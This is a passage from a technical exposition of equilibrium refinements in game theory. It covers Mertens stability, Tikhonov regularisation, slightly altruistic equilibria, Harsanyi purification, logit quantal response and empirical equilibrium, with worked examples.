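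The general proof uses payoff changes that may be less simple. In the game after entry, the responses that keep player 1 out include the equilibrium (R, r), with index +1, and a mixed equilibrium with index −1. Their indices cancel, so some equivalent version of this subgame, with different payoffs, has no equilibrium that would keep player 1 out. The payoff change may be large, so Pahl and Pimienta let chance send the players to the changed subgame with a small probability ε, and do not tell player 2 whether chance or player 1's entry led there. If player 1 always stayed out, player 2 would move only in the changed subgame, where no equilibrium would keep player 1 out. As ε shrinks, the whole game approaches one equivalent to the original, but it has no equilibrium near the component.

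### Choosing between payoff changes and mistakes

A component with a non-zero index can still include weakly dominated strategies, as the one with Left and Right shows. Mertens addressed the failures of the original stable sets by using a stronger test, while still perturbing games only through players' mistakes. Roughly, he required a signed count of the nearby equilibria of the perturbed games to be non-zero, instead of requiring only that every perturbed game have a nearby equilibrium. His stable sets are connected, contain a proper equilibrium and satisfy the other properties on Kohlberg and Mertens's list. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) notes that every component with a non-zero index contains such a set.

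Govindan and Wilson argue for these stable sets from three axioms rather than from players' mistakes. The axioms apply to rules that assign to each finite game some closed, connected sets of equilibria, called solutions.

1. Each solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which every player's plan is optimal at each stage, taking into account small mistakes by the others.
2. Solutions do not change if we add weakly dominated strategies that create no new equilibria and do not affect how the original players rank their old strategies under corresponding beliefs.
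3. Solutions do not change if we add outside players whose choices are strategically irrelevant to the original players.

Mertens's stability satisfies all three axioms. Govindan and Wilson prove that, for generic payoffs in a game with several stages, if a rule satisfies the axioms, every solution it selects contains a stable set. Strengthening the second and third axioms gives a parallel theorem that every solution is a component with a non-zero index, once we remove duplicate strategies.

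The table with Top and Bottom illustrates the stronger axiom on dominated strategies. When Top is player 1's only action, player 2 has no reason to prefer either column. Adding Bottom, which player 1 would never choose, gives player 2 a reason to prefer Left. If player 2's payoffs in the added row were reversed, player 2 would have a reason to prefer Right. The stronger axiom requires all three games to have the same solutions, so a solution concept that satisfies it cannot discard Right in one game and Left in another. The weaker axiom applies only if adding the row doesn't change player 2's ranking of the columns, for example because both columns give player 2 the same payoff in that row.

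Govindan and Wilson prefer stability because they regard excluding weakly dominated strategies as fundamental. That preference is persuasive if the modelled payoffs are exact, but if they are only approximate, a tie at Top is weak evidence about what player 2 wants, and the axiom that keeps both columns seems more cautious. Govindan and Wilson also concede that verifying stability in applications is "a forbidding task".

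### Sets of strategies and single outcomes

One objection to all of these concepts is that a set of equilibria predicts less than a single equilibrium. Dilmé (2024) argues in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes* that sets are also harder to interpret and use, and that this is why economists rarely apply Kohlberg and Mertens's stability.

In a game with several stages and generic payoffs, all equilibria in a component lead to the same outcome, meaning the same probability for each way the game can end. They differ only in what players would do at points that play never reaches. In the entry game, for example, player 2 can threaten r with any probability from 1/3 to 1, but player 1 stays out in every case. A component therefore gives a definite prediction of what an observer would see.

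Many models do not have generic payoffs because, as Dilmé points out, signals that do not affect payoffs, convenient functional forms and constant discount factors all create ties. Dilmé's alternative selects outcomes directly and works for every finite game. An outcome is sequentially stable if, for every sequence of vanishing mistakes at the players' individual moves, it is a limit of outcomes of approximate equilibria. In these equilibria, a player deliberately chooses an action only if it is within εₙ of optimal when the player moves, with εₙ → 0. Equivalently, the outcome must survive every pattern of small mistakes, but the analyst may add a small payoff change to help it survive.

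Dilmé applies this to the beer–quiche game of Cho and Kreps. Player 1 is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees the breakfast but not the type, and wants to fight only a weak opponent. Player 1 gets 2 for avoiding a fight and 1 for the preferred breakfast, which is beer for the strong type and quiche for the weak type. In one equilibrium outcome, player 2 does not fight and both types choose quiche, because player 2 would fight if player 1 chose beer.

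Suppose the strong type chooses beer by mistake far more often than the weak type does. The weak type gets 3 from quiche and at most 2 from beer, so it never chooses beer deliberately. Player 2 then infers from beer that player 1 is strong and does not fight. The strong type therefore gets 3 from beer instead of 2 from quiche, so the quiche outcome does not survive. The outcome in which both types choose beer is the only sequentially stable one.

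Allowing approximate optimality guarantees that such an outcome exists, but it also makes every Nash equilibrium outcome sequentially stable in finite games where everyone moves once and simultaneously. The concept is also not invariant. In the entry game, staying out is sequentially stable if player 1 first decides whether to enter and then chooses L or R. If player 1 instead chooses between staying out, L and R in one step, staying out is not sequentially stable, because a mistaken L may be much more likely than a mistaken R. Player 2 would then answer with ℓ, and player 1 would prefer L to staying out.

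The reply about single outcomes fails in the public-good game. The players move simultaneously, and every point on the segment is a different outcome, so the essential set does not determine who provides the effort.

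## Adding one small fixed term to the payoffs

No division of effort on the pair survives every small change in payoffs, but one may survive if the analyst adds a term of fixed form and lets only its size, ε, fall to zero. The prediction then depends on that term, so the analyst needs a good reason for choosing it.

### A small quadratic cost

Subtract (ε/2)xᵢ² from each player's payoff, so that each further unit of effort costs a little more than the one before. On the pair with δ = 1, both players are active in every equilibrium. If player 2 made no effort, player 1 would stop where b′(x₁) = c + εx₁. That is above c, the cost of player 2's first unit, so player 2 would want to contribute. Both players' efforts therefore satisfy

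b′(x₁ + x₂) = c + εxᵢ.

The left-hand side is the same for both players, so x₁ = x₂. With the logarithmic benefit used earlier and c = 1, each player's effort is about 0.456 at ε = 0.1 and 0.495 at ε = 0.01. As ε falls to zero, the equilibrium converges to (1/2, 1/2).

This method is called Tikhonov regularisation, after the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, and it works in a whole class of games. Suppose each player chooses a number from a closed, bounded interval, and each payoff is smooth and concave in the player's own action. Let Fᵢ(x) be player i's net marginal cost, which is the derivative of i's payoff with respect to xᵢ with the sign reversed. In the public-good game, Fᵢ(x) = c − b′(xᵢ + δsᵢ). A game is monotone if, for any two profiles x and y,

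Σ(Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y))(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0.

Roughly, in a monotone game, when several players change their actions at once, net marginal costs tend to rise for those who do more and fall for those who do less. The pair is monotone at δ = 1 because both players have the net marginal cost c − b′(x₁ + x₂), which rises with their total effort. Zero-sum games are also monotone if each player's payoff is concave in the player's own action.

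In these games, x is an equilibrium exactly when ΣFᵢ(x)(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every profile y, since no player can then gain by moving in either direction. Adding the quadratic cost changes Fᵢ(x) to Fᵢ(x) + εxᵢ. Below, x·z denotes Σxᵢzᵢ and ‖x‖² denotes x·x.

1. The perturbed game has an equilibrium because payoffs are continuous and concave in own actions. Suppose it has two, x and y. Adding the equilibrium condition for x, tested against y, to the condition for y, tested against x, gives Σ(Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y))(xᵢ − yᵢ) + ε‖x − y‖² ≤ 0. Monotonicity makes the first sum non-negative, so x = y.
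2. Call this single equilibrium x(ε), and let z be any equilibrium of the original game. Adding their two conditions in the same way and using monotonicity leaves x(ε)·(z − x(ε)) ≥ 0, or ‖x(ε)‖² ≤ x(ε)·z.
3. Let x(ε) converge to some x̄ along a sequence with ε → 0. By the closed-graph property, x̄ is an equilibrium of the original game, and step 2 gives ‖x̄‖² ≤ x̄·z. It follows that ‖z‖² ≥ ‖x̄‖² + ‖z − x̄‖².

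So x̄ has a smaller norm than every other equilibrium. Only one equilibrium can have this property, so every convergent sequence has the same limit, and x(ε) converges to the equilibrium of least norm. On the pair, this equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2), the point of the segment closest to the origin.

Tatarenko and Hacker (2026), in *Tikhonov regularization for monotone v-GNE problems with non-linear constraints*, use this classical theorem to compute equilibria when players also share constraints, such as a limit on a common resource. They point out that other algorithms for monotone games may reach different equilibria from different starting points, while the least-norm equilibrium is the same for every algorithm. An analyst can also select it without knowing the set of equilibria. This answers the objection that the analyst had to choose x* before writing down the earlier penalty for moving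 away from it. But the method can also penalize distance from any reference point r, in which case it selects the equilibrium closest to r, so the analyst is still making a choice by using zero as the reference point.

### Equal costs and units of measurement

Suppose the two players' quadratic costs have different weights, ε₁ and ε₂. Both players are still active, and now ε₁x₁ = ε₂x₂, so

x₁/x₂ = ε₂/ε₁.

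If player 1's cost has three times the weight of player 2's, the limit is (1/4, 3/4). Every other interior division is the limit for some ratio of weights, and the two extreme divisions are limits as the ratio goes to zero or infinity.

The least-norm equilibrium therefore depends on the units of measurement. If we record player 1's effort in half-units and leave player 2's as it was, player 1's numbers double and player 1's quadratic cost quadruples. The limit moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/5, 4/5) in the original units, although nothing about the players has changed.

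Some quadratic costs are real. A farmer's tenth hour of work in a day is more tiring than the first, and the losses in a power line grow with the square of the current. But these costs lead to a prediction of equal efforts only if they are equally strong for both players, even though each is negligible. For two farmers, that is as strong an assumption as the earlier one that both learn equally well from each other's trials.

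The term can also be part of how players adjust their actions. *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2020) studies players who know only the cost of the action they have just taken. Each player tries random actions around a current average, estimates from the resulting costs which direction lowers the cost, and moves the average in that direction and slightly toward zero. In a monotone game with smooth costs, the averages converge to the least-norm equilibrium with probability one if the random variation and the pull toward zero fade at suitable rates. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, notes that a similar rule without the pull need not converge in a monotone game. This is a good reason to build the pull into an algorithm, but it is much weaker evidence about farmers, because they have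 no obvious tendency to move toward zero effort at equal rates.

### Networks and payoffs outside the theorem

Few networks satisfy the theorem's main assumption. At δ = 1, the public-good game is monotone only if each connected part of the network is a complete graph, in which every player has a link to every other.

To see why, suppose a connected part is not complete. Then some player j in it has two neighbours, i and k, who are not linked to each other. Start from a profile in which everyone is active, and let i and k each raise their effort by h while j reduces effort by h.

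- The total effort that benefits i, own effort plus that of neighbours, stays the same, because i's increase offsets j's reduction. The same is true for k, so Fᵢ and Fₖ do not change.
- The total that benefits j rises by h, so Fⱼ rises while j's own effort falls.

Only j's effort changes, so j's term is the only non-zero one in the sum that defines monotonicity, and it is negative. Conversely, all members of a complete part benefit from the same total effort, so the argument for the pair applies to them. Of the roughly 11.7 million connected networks of ten players, only the complete one is monotone.

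The line of three is not monotone, and the quadratic cost has the opposite effect there. The line's equilibria are (0, 1, 0), with norm 1, and (1, 0, 1), with norm √2, and only the second survives. At (0, 1, 0), the quadratic cost makes the middle player contribute slightly less than 1. The end players were only weakly inactive, so they start to contribute. Their combined contributions make the middle player cut back further, which leads the end players to contribute still more.

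This process does not stop at a nearby equilibrium. Suppose the end players each made an effort of p and the middle player an effort of q, all positive. The middle player would benefit from a larger total than the end players, so its b′ would be lower and q would have to be less than p. But for small ε both totals, p + q and 2p + q, must be close to 1, so p would be close to 0 and q close to 1, which contradicts q < p. The only equilibrium for small ε therefore has an inactive middle player, and it converges to (1, 0, 1) as ε goes to 0.

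*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) adds a small term λH, where H is strongly concave, to the payoffs of games with a concave potential. The perturbed potential has a single maximum, which is an equilibrium, and the choice of H determines which maximum of the original potential it approaches as λ goes to zero. The perturbed game has no other equilibrium if the players' common benefit is differentiable, but it may have many others if the benefit has a kink.

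In their example, two players each choose a number from −100 to 100, and each receives 5 − |x₁ + x₂| − λ(x₁² + x₂²). At λ = 0.1 the potential has its only maximum at (0, 0), but (4, −4) is also an equilibrium. If player 1 moves from 4 toward zero, the quadratic term raises the payoff by at most 0.8 per unit, while the absolute-value term lowers it by 1 per unit. In general, (t, −t) is an equilibrium whenever 2λ|t| ≤ 1. When λ is at most 0.005, the quadratic term eliminates none of the unperturbed game's equilibria.

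### Terms chosen to steer the outcome

Someone who can change the payoffs can choose the equilibrium by adding a small term. *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (2012) treats selection in monotone games as a two-level problem, in which a designer optimises some criterion over the set of equilibria. Benenati, Ananduta and Grammatico (2022), in *Optimal selection and tracking of generalized Nash equilibria in monotone games*, give algorithms that let the players compute the best equilibrium for such a criterion and follow it approximately as the game changes.

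*Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico, 2026) lets the leader in a leader-follower game select among the followers' equilibria. The leader adds βφ(x) to every follower's cost, where φ is a strongly convex function of the whole profile. If the followers' original game is monotone, the perturbed game has a single equilibrium for each β > 0. As β falls to zero, this equilibrium converges to the original equilibrium with the lowest φ. A quadratic φ gives Tikhonov's method. Other convex terms work similarly; entropy, for example, leads to logit choice probabilities. In the two-player example, a leader who wanted player 1 to do three quarters of the work could use φ(x) = (x₁ − 3/4)² + (x₂ − 1/4)².

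Cianchi and colleagues simulate a community of households trading electricity on a 13-node network. The manager, as leader, sets trading prices and uses φ to discourage heavy loads on the grid and encourage renewable generation. The leader does not need to know the followers' costs. At each step, it observes their responses to the current decision and to a slightly different one, adjusts the decision, and reduces β.

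The proof of how fast this algorithm converges assumes that the followers' equilibrium is never further from its limit than a fixed multiple of β, which is false in some monotone games. Consider one follower with the cost x⁴/4, whose best choice is 0, and let φ(x) = (x − 1)²/2. Under the assumed bound, the follower would be within 0.001 of zero at β = 0.001, but it chooses about 0.097. The equilibrium still converges to the right limit, but a very small incentive can leave it much further away than the proof assumes.

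As a policy, an incentive needs no justification beyond the leader's ability to add it. It predicts nothing about players whom nobody is steering.

### A small weight on other players' payoffs

Players may care slightly about one another. De Marco and Morgan (2007), in *Slightly Altruistic Equilibria in Normal Form Games*, replace each payoff uᵢ by

uᵢ + ε × (the sum of the other players' payoffs).

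A slightly altruistic equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these games along at least one sequence with ε → 0. One exists if action sets are compact and convex, and payoffs are continuous and concave in each player's action separately. Every finite game therefore has one in mixed strategies.

One of their examples shows what the refinement removes. Player 1 chooses the row, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

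| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

Player 2's choice never affects their own payoff, and player 1 gets 1 from either row if player 2 chooses R. So T with any mixture of L and R is an equilibrium, and so is R with any mixture of T and B. If each player also puts a small weight on the other's payoff, player 2 prefers L whenever player 1 might choose T, and player 1 prefers B against R, so only (T, L) and (B, R) remain equilibria.

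Allowing for small mistakes selects different equilibria than slight altruism does. T weakly dominates B, so perfect equilibria never use B, but they allow any mixture of L and R alongside T. Slight altruism keeps B because B raises player 2's payoff from 0 to 3 without lowering player 1's.

In both surviving equilibria, each player helps the other as much as possible without leaving the set of equilibria. De Marco and Morgan prove that all slightly altruistic equilibria have this property under a condition weaker than monotonicity, if payoffs are also smooth and concave in each player's action. The property doesn't rule out any of the pair's equilibria. For any effort x₂ by player 2, the only effort by player 1 that gives an equilibrium is 1 − x₂, so player 1 cannot help player 2 more without leaving the set.

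Slight altruism accordingly discards nothing on the pair. The derivative of each player's new payoff with respect to own effort is (1 + ε)b′(s) − c, where s is total effort. Any division of the total that solves

(1 + ε)b′(s) = c

is an equilibrium. With the logarithmic benefit and c = 1, the total is 1 + 2ε. For any α from 0 to 1, the division (αs, (1 − α)s) converges to (α, 1 − α), so the whole segment survives.

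This result depends on both players having exactly the same weight. If player 1's weight is ε₁ and player 2's is a smaller ε₂, player 1 contributes until (1 + ε₁)b′(s) = c. At that total, (1 + ε₂)b′(s) is below c, so player 2 contributes nothing. The only equilibrium that survives is (1, 0), in which the more generous player contributes everything, however small the difference in weights. With unequal quadratic costs, by contrast, the division depends on the ratio of the weights.

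De Marco and Morgan consider requiring an equilibrium to survive every choice of weights, including unequal ones, and show that some games then have no surviving equilibrium. In their example, player 1 chooses between an action that is better for player 2 and one that is better for player 3, so which equilibrium survives depends on which of them player 1 favours. The pair is an even simpler case, since reversing the order of ε₁ and ε₂ moves the surviving equilibrium from one end of the segment to the other.

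On the line of three, both equilibria persist under a common weight. At (1, 0, 1), the middle player already benefits from twice the stand-alone effort, so a small concern for the neighbours does not make contributing worthwhile. At (0, 1, 0), the middle player has two neighbours to help and so raises effort until b′(x₂) = c/(1 + 2ε). An end player has only one neighbour and would contribute only if b′(x₂) were above c/(1 + ε), so the end players remain inactive. The quadratic cost, by contrast, removes this equilibrium because it lowers the middle player's effort.

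De Marco and Morgan offer reciprocal altruism as their justification, the idea that people help each other because they expect help in return. They take this idea from Hume through the game theorist Ken Binmore. They also cite experiments in which people appear to give weight to others' payoffs. This evidence supports a positive ε more than it supports equal weights, and the result for the pair depends on the weights being equal. Karagözoğlu, Keskin and Sağlam (2013), in *A minimally altruistic refinement of Nash equilibrium*, use lexicographic preferences instead of small weights, so others' payoffs matter only when a player's own payoffs tie. The pair's equilibria are all strict, so breaking ties in this way would remove none of them.

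### A small belief in one's own influence

Economists often model large markets and electorates as games with a continuum of players. Such games can have equilibria that no finite version has, because no individual can affect the aggregate. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1 and everyone's payoff is the average choice. With finitely many players, each one raises the average by choosing 1, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 1. In a continuum, nobody can change the average, so every profile is an equilibrium.

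Barlo and Carmona (2011), in *Strategic behavior in non-atomic games*, perturb players' beliefs about their influence. Each player believes their own action has weight ε in the aggregate and everyone else's actions together have weight 1 − ε. A strategic equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these perturbed games as ε → 0. They prove that one exists, at least as a distribution of actions, if payoffs are continuous and the action set is compact, and that it is always a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the example, each player believes that choosing 1 raises the average by ε, so almost everyone chooses 1 in the only strategic equilibrium.

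Their model of competing firms has a continuum of equilibria much like the pair's. Each firm chooses an output x at a unit cost of 1, and the price is 2 − X, where X is average output. A firm's profit is (1 − X)x. If X = 1, every output earns zero profit, so any division of output with an average of 1 is an equilibrium. A firm that believes in its own influence ε instead expects a profit of

(1 − (1 − ε)X − εx)x = (1 − (1 − ε)X)x − εx².

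The belief adds a quadratic cost, as in Tikhonov's method. All firms have the same best output, (1 − (1 − ε)X)/(2ε), and setting this equal to X gives X = 1/(1 + ε). As ε falls to zero, every firm's output converges to 1, which rules out the unequal divisions. Equal outputs have the smallest average square of all divisions with an average of 1, so the selected equilibrium is again the one with the least norm.

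Barlo and Carmona acknowledge that players in the perturbed game are not rational, since each believes that they alone have influence and ignores that others might think the same. This belief is false in a continuum, but it gives the correct equilibrium output for a finite market. With n firms, each firm's true weight in average output is 1/n, and in equilibrium each produces n/(n + 1), which equals 1/(1 + ε) with ε = 1/n. The quadratic term is therefore much better justified here than on the pair, because it represents a real effect that the continuum model leaves out.

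Equal outputs still require equal beliefs. Suppose half the firms attribute three times as much influence to themselves as the other half do. As all beliefs shrink to zero in the same proportion, the first half's output converges to 0.75 and the other half's to 1.25, if the firms have enough capacity. When firms are the same size, the finite market gives a reason to rule out such unequal beliefs, because each firm has the same weight of 1/n.

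## Independent random shocks to each player's payoffs

A fixed term, such as a small quadratic penalty, changes the game in a way that every player knows. In the disturbed games that John Harsanyi proposed in 1973, small random shocks affect each player's payoffs, and players observe their own shocks but know only the distribution of everyone else's. Harsanyi wanted to explain why anyone would play a mixed equilibrium. A player who mixes must be indifferent between the actions involved, so has no reason to choose them with exactly the probabilities that the equilibrium requires.

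### Mixing without tossing a coin

Suppose two players each choose X or Y. Each gets a if both choose X, b if both choose Y, and 0 if their choices differ, where a > b > 0. Then (X, X) and (Y, Y) are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses X with probability b/(a + b), which makes the other player indifferent. For a = 2 and b = 1, this probability is 1/3.

Now give player i an extra εηᵢ for choosing X, where ηᵢ is a random number between −1 and 1 that only player i observes. All values in this range are equally likely, and the two players' numbers are independent. If the other player chooses X with probability q, player i's gain from choosing X instead of Y is

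2q − (1 − q) + εηᵢ = 3q − 1 + εηᵢ.

Player i therefore chooses X when ηᵢ is above (1 − 3q)/ε. If this threshold lies between −1 and 1, the probability of exceeding it is ½ − (1 − 3q)/(2ε). Setting that equal to q gives

q = (1 − ε)/(3 − 2ε).

The probability that a player chooses X is about 0.321 at ε = 0.1 and 0.332 at ε = 0.01, and it converges to 1/3 as ε goes to 0. Players do not randomize in the disturbed game. At ε = 0.1, each player chooses X if their own η is above about 0.36 and Y if it is below, so the choice looks random only to people who cannot see η. For ε below 1, "always X" and "always Y" are also equilibria, since no shock is large enough to make a player deviate.

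Harsanyi's purification theorem generalises the example. In almost all finite games, every equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of disturbed games in which players have a single best action for almost every shock. The shocks must be independent between players, since small but highly correlated shocks can select a single equilibrium. Their distributions must also give zero probability to ties between actions, whatever the other players do. The theorem holds for any sequence of such distributions that concentrates on zero.

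"Almost all" means all except a set of payoff tables with measure zero. Harsanyi proved in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* that almost all finite games, in this sense, have a finite, odd number of equilibria. Govindan, Reny and Robson (2003) later gave a simpler proof of the purification theorem in *A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem*. The earlier argument for the theorem uses the index of each equilibrium. Averaging over the shocks turns each player's best response into a continuous function of the others' behaviour, and this function approaches the original best response as the shocks shrink. In almost all games, each equilibrium is isolated and has index +1 or −1, so the disturbed game must have an equilibrium nearby when the shocks are small enough.

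The theorem justifies mixed equilibria but does not help to choose between equilibria. All three equilibria of the coordination game survive, as does every equilibrium of almost every other finite game.

### Which shocks to allow

*The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2023) shows that if the analyst may choose any distribution of shocks, every Nash equilibrium of every finite game is a limit, even in the exceptional games, which have ties in their payoffs. In Nash's example, where both players get 1 at (T, L) and 0 otherwise, suppose the shocks almost always favour B for player 1 and R for player 2 by about 1/n. With a much smaller probability, they can take any value. Player 2 then chooses L so rarely that T's advantage over B is smaller than 1/n, so player 1 almost always prefers B. Player 2 almost always prefers R for the same reason, and (B, R) survives. The shocks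 serve the same purpose as the earlier bonus for playing the predicted equilibrium.

If the shocks can be large, then for any behaviour in any finite game, some distribution of shocks makes that behaviour consistent with equilibrium, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Requiring each shock to average zero does not prevent this. In an example from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, one action pays 1 and another pays 2. A shock raises the first action's payoff by 2 with probability p and otherwise lowers it by just enough to make the average change zero. The player then chooses the first action with probability p, which can be any number below 1.

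Goeree and colleagues respond that applied work assumes shocks are independent and identically distributed across actions. With two actions, each shock is then equally likely to be the larger one, so a player chooses the action with the higher expected payoff more than half the time.

### From extreme-value shocks to logit choice

The choice probabilities have a simple formula when the shocks follow the extreme-value distribution, for which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−e⁻ᵗ). Suppose action k has an expected payoff of πₖ, and the player chooses the action with the highest πₖ + zₖ/λ, where each zₖ is an independent draw from this distribution. The parameter λ measures precision, so a higher λ means smaller shocks.

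1. Suppose the shock to action 1 is t. Action 1 beats action k if zₖ is below t + λ(π₁ − πₖ). The probability of this is exp(−e⁻ᵗ·rₖ), where rₖ = exp(λ(πₖ − π₁)).
2. Because the shocks are independent, we can multiply these probabilities over all the other actions. We then multiply by the density of z₁ at t, which is e⁻ᵗ exp(−e⁻ᵗ). The result is e⁻ᵗ exp(−S·e⁻ᵗ), where S is the sum of rₖ over all actions, including r₁ = 1.
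3. Integrating over t, with w = e⁻ᵗ, gives the integral of exp(−Sw) from 0 to infinity, which is 1/S.

The probability of choosing action 1 is therefore

exp(λπ₁) / Σₖ exp(λπₖ).

This is the logit rule, which some learning algorithms also produce by adding an entropy term to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses every action with equal probability, and as λ grows the probability of choosing a best action approaches 1. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, all players follow this rule and calculate their expected payoffs from the others' actual choice probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the idea in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* and proved that limits of these equilibria as λ → ∞ are Nash equilibria.

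Experimenters usually estimate λ instead of letting it go to infinity. Goeree and colleagues discuss an experiment in which two players each decide whether to insist or give way. If exactly one insists, that player gets 6 and the other gets 2; otherwise both get 0. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each gives way with probability 0.25. The observed frequency was 0.37, and the logit equilibrium at λ = 0.4 predicts about 0.4. This is some evidence for noisy choice, but not for taking λ to infinity, which removes the noise that improved the prediction.

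### The path from uniform play

In the coordination game with a = 2 and b = 1, both players must choose X with the same probability q in any logit equilibrium. If player 1 chose X more often, player 2 would have the stronger incentive to choose X and would choose it more often than player 1, a contradiction. The equilibrium condition is

ln(q/(1 − q)) = λ(3q − 1).

If q is between 1/3 and 1/2, the left side is negative and the right side is positive for any λ > 0, so there is no solution. The solutions therefore form two separate curves.

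- The upper curve starts at q = 1/2 when λ = 0 and rises toward 1. It reaches 0.8 at λ ≈ 0.99 and 0.99 at λ ≈ 2.33.
- The lower curve has q below 1/3 and begins only at λ ≈ 3.11, where it splits into two branches. As λ grows, q converges to 1/3 on one branch and to 0 on the other.

All three Nash equilibria are therefore limits of logit equilibria. At λ = 5, for instance, there are logit equilibria with q at about 0.0075, 0.27 and just under 1. But if we start from uniform play at λ = 0 and raise λ gradually, the path leads to (X, X), the equilibrium with payoff a. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that this procedure selects a single equilibrium in generic games.

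The shocks select (X, X) only if play also starts near uniform and follows the path as the noise fades. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, note that estimates of λ tend to rise as people repeat an experiment. This fits the idea that experience reduces noise, but it is much weaker evidence about where play starts. If a group already has a convention of choosing Y at λ = 5, a further rise in λ only strengthens that convention.

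Given that starting point, the selection of (X, X) does not depend on the logit rule. Under any rule that gives the better action more than half the probability, a player who expects X with probability above 1/3 will choose X more than half the time, so no continuous path of equilibria can cross from the region around (X, X) to the region around (Y, Y). Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, apply this kind of argument more widely. They study Nash equilibria connected by a path to uniform play under a broad class of rules that treat all players alike and all actions alike, and give conditions under which there is only one such equilibrium.

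When the players' interests differ, the form of the noise matters more. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) study a version with logarithmic noise, in which the path leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of payoffs. Suppose (X, X) pays 1 to player 1 and 16 to player 2, (Y, Y) pays 5 to each, and other outcomes pay 0. The sum is 5 for (X, X) and about 4.47 for (Y, Y), so the path leads to (X, X). Risk dominance, a standard criterion that here compares the products of the payoffs, selects (Y, Y), since 25 is greater than 16.

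Redundant actions can also reverse the selection. Suppose again that a = 2 and b = 1, but replace Y with three identical copies for each player. Uniform play now gives X a probability of 1/4, which is below 1/3, so Y is the better reply from the start and the logit path leads to (Y, Y). *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* required solutions to be invariant to such changes. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) points out a similar conflict in games with several stages when players follow the logit rule separately at each move. A path is therefore a credible prediction only if the analyst knows which options the players regard as distinct.

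### Empirical equilibrium

Velez and Brown define empirical equilibrium without choosing a particular noise distribution. They call a profile weakly payoff-monotone if a player chooses one action more often than another only when the first has a higher expected payoff. An empirical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that is a limit of such profiles. If people's behaviour is payoff-monotone, data can come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium only if it is an empirical equilibrium.

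In Nash's example, B is never better than T, so no payoff-monotone profile gives B a probability above 1/2. This rules out (B, R). But the definition does not exclude every weakly dominated action. Suppose player 2 has two actions, one of them strictly dominant. Player 1's first action always gives player 1 a payoff of 2, while the second gives 2 against the dominant action and 0 against the other. Perfect equilibrium requires player 1 to choose the first action with certainty, but empirical equilibrium only requires a probability of at least 1/2. Velez and Brown regard this as an advantage, because people repeatedly use weakly dominated actions in experiments.

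The size of losses also matters. Velez and Brown vary an example of Myerson's in which each player has the following payoffs, with c > 0.

| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −7 − c |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| 3 | −7 − c | −7 | −7 |

The profile (2, 2) is perfect for every c and proper for none. Near (2, 2), action 3 is much worse than action 1, so payoff-monotone players choose action 3 no more often than action 1. If the other player chooses actions 1 and 3 with probabilities p₁ and p₃, choosing action 1 instead of action 2 gains p₁ − c·p₃. For c ≤ 1 this gain cannot be negative, so action 2 cannot be the most common choice and (2, 2) is not empirical. For c > 1, (2, 2) is empirical, because p₃ can be close enough to p₁ to make the gain negative. Velez and Brown do not expect behaviour to change sharply at c = 1, but they find it plausible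 that people would avoid action 1 if it risked a loss of $100,000.

Empirical equilibria are also limits of equilibria of games with slightly different payoffs. Subtract from each player's payoff a cost f(σₖ) for each action k, where σₖ is the probability of choosing k. The function f is convex and falls from infinity at probability 0 to zero at probability 1. At the player's best choice, any two actions k and l satisfy

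πₖ − πₗ = f′(σₖ) − f′(σₗ).

Since f′ is increasing, the player chooses better actions more often. Conversely, if a profile gives every action positive probability and ranks the actions exactly as their payoffs do, we can choose the slopes of f to satisfy this equation. Velez and Brown prove that every empirical equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as the costs vanish.

These costs generate a special case of regular quantal response, a general model of noisy choice. Its response rules are continuous and give every action positive probability. A player chooses an action more often when that action's payoff rises, and chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The empirical equilibria are exactly the limits of regular quantal response equilibria as the players come to maximise their payoffs.

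Additive shocks cannot produce every empirical equilibrium. Suppose player 2 always prefers L to R, and player 1 has three actions that all yield 5 against L but yield 1, 2 and 4 against R. In one empirical equilibrium, player 2 chooses L and player 1 chooses the second and third actions with probability 1/2 each. If player 1's payoffs are subject to independent shocks with the same distribution for each action, the probability of the second action never exceeds 1/3.

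To see why, take any three different shocks and assign them to the actions in all six possible orders, which are equally likely. Let r be the small probability that player 2 chooses R. Before the shocks, the second action pays r more than the first and 2r less than the third. It can be the best action only if its shock is larger than the third action's, which is true in three of the six orders. In one of these, the first, second and third actions receive the low, high and middle shocks, so the second action is best only if the high shock exceeds the middle one by more than 2r. In another, the actions receive the high, middle and low shocks, so the second action is best only if that difference is less than r. These two conditions cannot both hold, so the second action is best in at most two of the six orders. Velez and Brown prove that whenever some player has at least three actions, there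 are payoffs with an empirical equilibrium that no additive shocks can approach, as long as the shocks always lead to payoff-monotone choices.

Payoff-monotonicity is a weaker assumption than any particular distribution of shocks, but it is demanding when payoffs tie. If all payoffs in a game are zero, the only empirical equilibrium is for everyone to choose uniformly at random, although every profile is proper. People with no reason to prefer one option may still favour the first on the list, and a payoff difference too small for the model to include could also lead them to favour one option.

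### Games played over time

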